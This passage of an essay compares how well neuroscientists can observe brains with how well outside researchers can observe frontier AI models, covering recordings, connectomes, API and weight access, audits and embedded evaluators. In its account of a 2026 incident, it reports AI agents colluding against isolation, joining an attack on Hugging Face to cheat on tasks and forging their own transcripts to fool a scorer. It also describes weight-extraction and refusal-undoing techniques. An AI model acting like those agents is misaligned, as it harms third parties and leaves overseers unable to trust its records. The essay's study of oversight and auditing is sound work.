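The pair of neurons in the earlier example shows how this is possible. Suppose a researcher knows the wiring and the inputs, and knows that both synapses have the same strength, w, but not its value. If A fires 8 times a second, w must be 0.5 and B must be firing 4 times a second, so recording A is enough to work out the activity of both neurons. If the two synapses could have different strengths, A's rate would not be enough. The synapse from B to A might have a strength of 0.5 with B firing 4 times a second, or a strength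 of 1 with B firing twice a second. The researcher would have to change the inputs and measure A again, or record B as well.

The number of recordings needed therefore depends on the circuit and on how many unknowns its neurons share, so the small subset needed in one network can't be converted into a percentage for a whole brain. One percent of a mouse's neurons would be 500,000 to 700,000. Microscopes have already filmed more than that at once, but only in the upper part of the cortex, and a useful sample might need to include deeper regions. The theory also assumes that the student has exactly the right connections, while real connectomes contain errors and leave out neuropeptides.

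Without a wiring diagram, recordings from a small part of a circuit can be misleading. According to *Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained RNNs*, a network trained on such recordings can match them but work by a different mechanism than the circuit does.

### Wiring maps can grow faster than recordings

In mammals, researchers are likely to have the wiring long before they have the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a "fundamental asymmetry". With enough money, a laboratory can divide a dead brain among many microscopes and image the pieces in parallel, but scattered light and heat limit imaging in a living brain, and more microscopes would not remove those limits.

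In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) expects that researchers will often know much more about a nervous system's structure than about its function. Many studies would then start with the wiring and use it to decide what to test. Seung used the fly's wiring diagram this way to predict that six types of visual neuron help the fly see shapes.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the general problem of inferring a circuit's function from its structure unsolved. Several sets of synaptic strengths often fit passive recordings equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence neurons and measure the effects. Very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, and these often lack information about the molecules at each synapse.

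One proposal is to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, to find out which details a model must include. If a few molecular labels predict the strength and sign of synapses, researchers could add the same labels to a wiring map of a mouse. Otherwise they could have a complete mouse connectome and still not know how strongly most of the mouse's neurons affect each other.

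## What outside researchers can see of frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, usually keep the weights secret, so most researchers lack the easy access that Olah describes. Developers decide what outside researchers can see, and most get only a chat window or a programming interface. A few evaluators see much more under contract, including unreleased models and records of their reasoning.

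### From a chat window to the weights

Anyone can type a question into a chatbot and read the reply. A programming interface, or API, lets software do the same, so a researcher can send thousands of prompts and compare the replies. This is called black-box access because the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. Researchers can use it to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but they can't see why it refuses. If the company places filters between the user and the model, the researcher is testing the filters too.

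Some interfaces also return probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

If a model were choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be 72, 27 and 1 percent. A researcher who sees only text has to estimate these probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the replies. Estimating a probability of 1 percent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 replies.

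Probabilities can also reveal part of a model's structure. A model computes its 100,000 or so scores from a much shorter list of activations in its last layer. If that list has 4,000 numbers, no more than 4,000 of the score lists a researcher collects can be linearly independent, so counting the independent ones gives the width of the layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this method to recover the last table of weights in two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

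Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, partly for competitive reasons. In 2025, Anthropic and Google also returned summaries for their main reasoning models. A summary may leave out details that a safety researcher needs. Even the raw text can omit or misstate the computation that led to the answer.

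Companies let customers fine-tune some of their models through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer queries the changed copy. A researcher can use this to test whether a little extra training undoes a model's refusals. This method is an imprecise form of perturbation, because the researcher chooses the examples but cannot choose or see which weights change.

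Evaluators under contract can see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and decided how much of it METR could publish.

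White-box access goes further still. A researcher with the weights can record every activation, change any of them and retrain the model at will.

### The debate over access for audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate. It argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss failures that white-box access would expose.

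Access to a model's weights makes it much easier to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to change one token in a 20-token prompt so that the model gives a forbidden answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible changes, and an auditor with black-box access has to try them one query at a time. An auditor with the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A single pass back through the network gives a rough estimate for all two million changes, so the auditor only needs to test the most promising ones.

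Casper and colleagues add that white-box access lets auditors look for the causes of a failure inside the network and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training has suppressed. They also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Companies give several reasons for refusing outside researchers fuller access. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and the company could not take it back. Competitors can train their own models on a model's outputs, particularly its detailed reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

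Security is a strong reason not to hand out copies of the weights, but a weaker reason to keep auditors from working on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms, interfaces that allow white-box tests without a download, and legal agreements. The commercial argument is harder to answer. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

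*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that queries test the actual system, work on any design and carry less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum for an informative audit may still be too little for a rigorous one. Black-box results also may not hold outside the settings that evaluators test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether they do.

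More recent proposals tie the depth of an auditor's access to the confidence the audit is meant to provide. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knows them could train its model to pass. MINT Lab quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a test arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

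### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what a company has shown to outsiders.

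The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. They received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some the investigators already had. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each return visit.

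To check whether transcripts were missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. But a sample of 100 can miss a small gap. If one message in 500 came from an agent missing from the dataset, the chance of drawing none of those messages would be 82 percent.

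The raw chains of thought showed motives that were unclear from the agents' actions alone. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. They also worked on forging their own transcripts, and wherever they explained why, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. At least 96 transcripts contained forged entries, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found only small tests of forgery but could not rule out subtler forgeries, so even an unredacted transcript may not accurately record what an agent did.

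OpenAI did not let the investigators query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and told them its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun an agent with a different prompt to see what had caused its behaviour. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. Their two main sources were text, so the investigation did not examine the activations behind the agents' reasoning.

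The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered the remaining 5 percent or so of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

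### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as the blogger Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

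On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. According to Reuters, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld information. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and units). Without the architecture, METR would struggle to do much interpretability research. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

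METR had deeper access in a separate project that began before the September pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

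Anthropic had already published a speed-up figure of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. METR got 1.9 using Anthropic's own index, and said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's 95 percent interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Private data mattered more in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

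METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

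An "external review" can also involve much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of that report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it made no redactions.

OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

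| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
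| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the closest to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues asked for, because Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. But their main audience is OpenAI's staff, and Zvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings.

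Critics argue that none of this gives assessors the access an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. However, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

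### What the law requires

American companies have made most of these arrangements voluntarily. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, but it does not require developers to give any evaluators access.

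The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. As adopted in 2024, the act gives the Commission these enforcement powers from August 2026. Neither law gives ordinary researchers a right to see a model's weights or activations.

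Even government evaluators may need a company's consent to test its models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

### Open-weight models

Researchers need no permission to look inside an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that they had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

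How far open-weight models lag behind depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026 and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model in that field. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

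*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would become nearly eight. One caveat in the analysis is that the outside companies that run open models for these tests may degrade the models' performance, which would inflate the gap. Closed developers also use unreleased models internally, so open models are probably further behind the most capable model in existence than behind the best released one.

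Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, shows how much such access reveals. It is weaker than today's leading open models, but Meta published its dimensions and its structure is simple. The model has 126 layers. As it processes a token, each layer passes on a list of 16,384 numbers, and each also contains 53,248 internal units. The number of values a researcher can record for one token is

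126 × (16,384 + 53,248) = 8,773,632.

At two bytes per value, that is about 17.5 megabytes per token, or 17.5 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. This count leaves out attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens. Each of the 126 layers has 128 attention heads, and each head assigns every token so far a weight that determines how much that token contributes. At the thousandth token, this adds about 16 million values (126 × 128 × 1,000).

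Running the model requires expensive hardware, because the weights alone fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many newer models use only some of their units for each token, so they produce fewer values relative to their size. Developers often withhold the training data even when they release the weights, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour to its origin in training.

### A finding inside Claude

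Some of the most detailed interpretability research uses closed models, which only their developers can study this way without special permission. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that some of the middle layers of a language model contain a set of representations that the model can put into words. The paper compares these to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience about the small part of the brain's activity that people can report and use for deliberate reasoning.

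Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which show how much each output changes when each of the network's internal values, called activations, changes slightly. If the derivative of a word's score with respect to an activation is 2, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.2. Researchers need access to the network's internals to compute this table, so they can't apply the lens to Claude through a chat window or an ordinary API.

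Outsiders can test the method on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is evidence that the method works outside Anthropic. The reproduction can't confirm the measurements in Claude, and a different model might lack the same structure.

Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they based their commentary on several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the research was still under way. Anthropic changed its paper partly in response to their questions. They could judge whether the results fitted their theory, but their evidence about Claude's activations came from Anthropic.

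## Whether the observability gap is closing

Both the size of the observability gap and whether it is closing depend on the brain, the model and the measure a researcher chooses. Neuroscientists can record about half of a worm's neurons at once, but only about one in 860 million of a person's. AI researchers can record every unit in an open-weight model, but none in a closed model that they access through its interface.

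### Four nervous systems and two kinds of model

The figures below are the best available for each dimension. They come from different experiments, and nobody has measured everything in one column in a single animal.

| | Worm | Larval zebrafish | Mouse | Human | Open-weight model | Closed model through its interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded at once | About 150 of 302 neurons, 1.7 times a second | 71,721 of 100,000 to 140,000 neurons, about once a second | About 1 million of 50 to 70 million neurons, twice a second | About 100 of 86 billion neurons, fast enough to time spikes | Every unit, exactly | None |
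| Wiring and connection strengths | All neurons mapped; effects measured for 66% of pairs in the head | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished; strengths unknown | 0.2% of the brain mapped; strengths guessed from synapse size | A millionth of the brain mapped; strengths unknown | Every weight, exactly | Almost none |
| Perturbation | Single neurons | Mostly whole regions | Groups of cells, or cell-sized targets near the surface | Large populations of cells | Any unit or weight | Prompts, and fine-tuning of some models |
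| Repeating an experiment | A few hours of imaging per worm | Hours, in a brain that is still growing | Weeks for some neurons | 10 to 20 minutes in surgery, years with an implant | Without limit, from the same state | Many times, until the company changes the model |
| Studying the same specimen | Shared data; neurons have counterparts in other worms | Shared data | Shared data; cortical cells have no exact counterparts in other mice | Shared data | Identical copies for everyone | Everyone can query it, but outsiders cannot open it |

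The figure for neural activity in humans comes from recordings made during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that isolated 596 neurons across eight patients with Neuropixels probes, but only about 100 at a time. Utah arrays can stay in the brain for years, but they often record well under 150 separate neurons. Neuralink's newer implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, and three people with paralysis had used it for over 4,900 hours by 2025.

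Nobody can yet switch chosen single neurons on or off in a living person's brain. Magnetic stimulation and deep brain electrodes affect large populations of cells. Researchers can control single human neurons only in slices of surgically removed tissue. In zebrafish larvae, light can in principle target one cell, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that this remains difficult to do reliably and most experiments target regions instead. One recent system films the whole brain of a freely swimming larva and stimulates a chosen region whenever the fish pauses.

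The worm's 66 percent is not a table of weights, because the measured effects include signals that pass through other neurons. Outsiders once recovered a single table of weights from each of two small closed models, but they cannot in general work out the rest from a model's replies. *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example. A network has one input, u, and three hidden units with the weights a, b and c. It adds up the units' outputs, and each unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. If all three weights are positive, the output is

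y = (a + b + c) × u for positive u, and 0 for negative u.

The weights 1, 2 and 3 then give the same output as 2, 2 and 2 for every input. The paper also finds architectures in which an observer could tell the true weights from nearby alternatives, but only under certain conditions.

### Comparison with open-weight models

The zebrafish larva is the best-recorded animal by share of neurons. The two-hour recording behind ZAPBench contains about 8,000 measurements of each of 71,721 neurons, or 574 million values in total. Llama 3.1 405B produces 8.8 million unit activations per token, so it passes that total after about 65 tokens, which is two or three sentences of text.

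Part of this difference is size, since the model has far more units than the fish has neurons. But the fish recording is also far from complete. It covers 51 to 72 percent of the fish's neurons and takes a measurement every 0.9 seconds, too slowly to catch most spikes. The information rate is the number of neurons recorded times the number of measurements per second, with the latter capped at 200. The fish recording reaches 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the rate of a complete recording, while a researcher with Llama's weights gets 100 percent.

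No laboratory has measured the strength of every connection in any animal. State of Brain Emulation's *Research Report* (2025) counts about 6,200 synapses in the worm, and most of their strengths are unknown, whereas Llama's 405 billion parameters are all stored in a file. A forum essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, compares scanning a brain to knowing a network's weights. It defines a scan as finding which neurons connect, through which synapses and with what strengths, and no current connectome fully meets that definition.

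Repeatability matters because a single experiment rarely settles how a network works. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many interventions a researcher needs to establish a claim about a network's inner workings. The minimum average number is

N = ln(1/α) ÷ D,

where α is the accepted risk of wrongly asserting the claim. D is how much information each trial provides, on average, to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. With a 5 percent risk, ln(1/α) is about 3. If D is 0.1, the researcher needs at least 30 trials, and if D is 0.001, at least 3,000.

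Some claims need many more interventions. One of the team's tests concerned integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole instead of as separate parts. Certifying that a simulated network of only four units exceeded a given level took a median of 39,000 interventions. In their worm experiments, Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds. At that rate, 39,000 interventions would take 13.5 days, almost a worm's entire life, and one of their sessions allowed about 80.

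Such numbers are manageable in an artificial network. He, Wu and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them by intervening on the running models. One claim was that exactly two attention heads are enough to carry the answer to a question. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) calls artificial networks "fully observable" and "fully malleable", and describes how neuroscientists use them for experiments that are impossible in a living animal.

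However, access to one model does not ensure that findings about it apply to others. He, Wu and colleagues compared language models that shared a design and training recipe and differed only in their random starting values. All the models solved the same grammatical task almost perfectly, but by a strict criterion some needed two attention heads to carry the answer and others needed three. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they move from one mouse to another, although interpretability researchers can at least return to the first model.

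### Comparison with closed models

Neuroscientists arguably see more of the inside of their subject than outside researchers see of closed AI models, though the outside researchers can observe far more behaviour under controlled conditions. The claim about internal access is true if one counts the units recorded. Neuroscientists can record 150 neurons in a worm, a million in a mouse and about 100 in a patient, while outside researchers can record no activations in a closed model. A chain of thought does not add to this count because it is text, not a record of activations.

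The advantage is small for the human brain, where 100 neurons are a tiny sample. AI researchers can also study open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones, much as neuroscientists study mice as stand-ins for people. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Nobody outside the companies can check how good the stand-ins are, because the designs of the closed models are secret.

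The second half of the claim is better supported. Software can send a model the same prompt 10,000 times, and the model has no memory of earlier runs. Showing a mouse a ten-second video clip 10,000 times would take about 28 hours nonstop, and the mouse would get bored, fall asleep or get used to the clip long before the end. So neuroscientists usually show a clip far fewer times. In the MICrONS recordings, each repeated clip appeared ten times per scan.

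Behavioural data cannot always substitute for recordings from inside a network. He, Wu and colleagues built two small networks that respond to every input with the same probabilities after the same delay. The units form loops in one network, while signals pass straight along a chain in the other. Comparing inputs with outputs cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit identifies the network at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

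This favours the neuroscientists, but the same paper shows how little researchers can learn from an incomplete recording. When one of the four units was not recorded, the data were consistent with values of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits. The maximum for such a network is 1.21 bits. More data of the same kind would not have narrowed the range. In a larger network with two hidden units, setting one of them to a chosen value a single time distinguished two mechanisms that had looked identical.

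Recordings from worms and zebrafish miss far more than one neuron. Neuroscientists can compensate when they can stimulate the missing cells, which is often possible in worms but almost never in people. Their advantage in studying mechanism over someone who can only use an AI model through a chat window is therefore clearest in small animals. But an AI researcher can test how any closed model behaves in a thousand slightly different situations more easily than a neuroscientist can with any animal.

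### Comparison with evaluators who have more access

Evaluators under contract see more than ordinary users do, but usually not the model's activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) reported that companies often limited outside evaluators to querying the model, sometimes with access to its chains of thought. The evaluators had days instead of weeks for testing, and often could not verify what the company told them about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

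Later arrangements change different rows of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines white-box access as full access to activations, weights and architecture. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic falls short of this because it excludes the model's architecture. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models could come much closer. If its "deep access" covers all activations and allows changes to them, Goodfire's researchers will see as much activity as they would in an open-weight model.

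Some evaluators can also study a model's development in a way that biologists cannot study an animal's. OpenAI has promised METR saved versions of a model from one large training run, which would let METR compare the same model before and after a change in behaviour. Biologists have mapped the worm's wiring at five stages of development, but each map required killing the worm, so the maps come from different animals.

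Sharing is improving much less. METR's and Redwood's investigators could not rerun most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, and other researchers could not check the investigators' work on the same transcripts. Anyone can download the ZAPBench data on a zebrafish larva's brain activity, while only a handful of people are allowed to examine a frontier model's internals, and the account they then publish is redacted.

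### Three measures that disagree

The observability gap can be measured by the share of a brain's neurons that researchers record, the absolute number of neurons or the information rate. These measures can give very different results, as two recordings of zebrafish larvae show. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Ahrens and colleagues recorded about 80,000 neurons, or 80 to 90 percent of the brain, once a second in 2013. In 2026, Wang and colleagues recorded 19,039 neurons 200 times a second in their best fish.

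In the 13 years between those recordings, the number of neurons recorded fell by three quarters, and so did the share of the brain's neurons, if both brains were about the same size. The information rate rose nearly 50-fold, from 80,000 to 3.8 million measurements a second. Researchers can now time spikes across most of the zebrafish brain for the first time, even though access to it got worse as measured by neuron count.

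Which recording is the best so far depends on which of these measures is used. The million-neuron recording of mouse cortex includes the most neurons. Calcium recordings of zebrafish larvae cover the largest share of a brain. Wang and colleagues' voltage recording has the highest information rate of the three, ahead of the mouse recording's 2.3 million measurements a second.

The share of neurons or units recorded is the fairest measure of whether brains are becoming as visible as open-weight models, because it does not depend on the size of either. The gap in absolute numbers can widen even as the recorded share of a brain rises. Neuroscientists captured 1.1 million neurons in the mouse film, and Llama has 8.8 million units, a difference of 7.7 million. If neuroscientists recorded twice as many neurons and developers released a model with twice as many units, the difference would grow to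 15.4 million. But the recorded share of the mouse brain would also double, from about 2 to 4 percent, while the model's share stayed at 100 percent.

The share of neurons recorded is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores speed and duration. A recording that captured 90 percent of the neurons once a minute would score well but reveal very little about how they work together. A careful answer therefore needs at least the share and the information rate.

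### Physical limits and company policy

Scattered light, heat and tissue damage limit what researchers can record in a living brain, and better equipment removes these limits slowly if at all. In people, doctors would also have to justify genetic changes and surgery that do not help the patient. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. No current technique comes close, but their forecast may be too pessimistic because nobody can rule out a method that does not exist yet.

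Cost limits wiring maps. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. At the recent zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. State of Brain Emulation (2025) uses a budget of $100 billion as its threshold for a human map, or about $1.16 per neuron.

Government policy also affects how well researchers can observe brains. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that many neuroscientists are excited about denser recordings and deeply anxious about cuts to research funding in the United States. A government can slow connectomics within a single budget year by cutting funds, but restoring them would not remove physical limits on recording, such as how far light can travel through tissue.

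Access to closed models has no comparable physical limit, because the activations already exist in a company's computers and its engineers can record them. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that access for outsiders remains "dependent on developer discretion". A company could give a researcher access to all of the activations in a day by letting that person work on its internal systems, although making this secure for many people would take longer. Going from recording 2 percent of a mouse's neurons to recording all of them would take about ten years even if the fastest published trend held.

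Companies can withdraw access as quickly as they grant it. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after researchers used them to recover model weights. Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access and reportedly declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Legislators could require a minimum level of access, but neither the European nor the Californian law gives ordinary researchers a right to see activations.

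Publishing the weights is the only step a company cannot reverse, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Similarly, once a neuroscience laboratory has published a working microscope design or a connectome, other researchers can keep using it after the funding stops.

### Which predictions would settle the question

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from small animals and open-weight models. Researchers have finished wiring maps of several fruit flies. According to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news article from 2026, they are now mapping a zebrafish larva's whole brain, combining its wiring with neural activity and the molecular types of its neurons. The article also reports that another team has combined wiring and activity data from part of the elephantfish's hindbrain to study learning. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain,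 bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that researchers can now start building models of whole brains from their molecules and wiring, first for the worm, then for the zebrafish, the mouse and eventually people.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a forum post announcing Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, says that neuroscientists are collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons. The survey itself, however, reports that no recording has captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and its summary names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models.

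This optimistic case can be tested against recordings of zebrafish larvae. Wang and colleagues' best recording covered 14 to 19 percent of a larva's neurons at 200 measurements a second, assuming a larva has 100,000 to 140,000 neurons. The information rate of leading recordings has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2008. If recordings of the larva keep that pace, they will reach 90 percent of neurons at that speed in about six to seven years, in 2032 or 2033. The website version of the survey uses a threshold of 95 percent for a whole brain, which would add only a few months. If the best recording at that speed still covers less than half of the neurons in 2033, the gap is not closing at the rate optimists expect, even in the animal that is easiest to film.

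The best evidence that the gap is not closing comes from mammals. The record for the mouse has stayed at about a million neurons since 2021, all in the upper part of the cortex. Newer techniques improve one measure but do worse on another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a voltage recording that followed just over 300 spiking mouse neurons at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes, and a microscope weighing under 3 grams that films about 1,000 neurons while the mouse moves freely. Researchers have begun to test chemicals that make living tissue more transparent, but these have not solved the problem of light scattering in deep regions.

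Sceptics would have to change their minds if a laboratory simultaneously recorded ten million neurons in one mouse, including cells well below the cortex, and could still distinguish individual cells. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* forecasts imaging of that many neurons for 2035. Recording ten million cells only at the surface would not solve the scattering problem.

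## What the gap means for alignment research that draws on neuroscience

Neuro-inspired alignment covers projects that need very different amounts of brain data. Some only borrow neuroscience's methods of analysis, while whole-brain emulation would need a nearly complete description of a human brain. The objection from the observability gap applies to all of them. Written out, it goes like this:

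1. Researchers can observe artificial networks fully, but only a small part of most brains.
2. How well researchers understand a system depends on how much of it they can observe.
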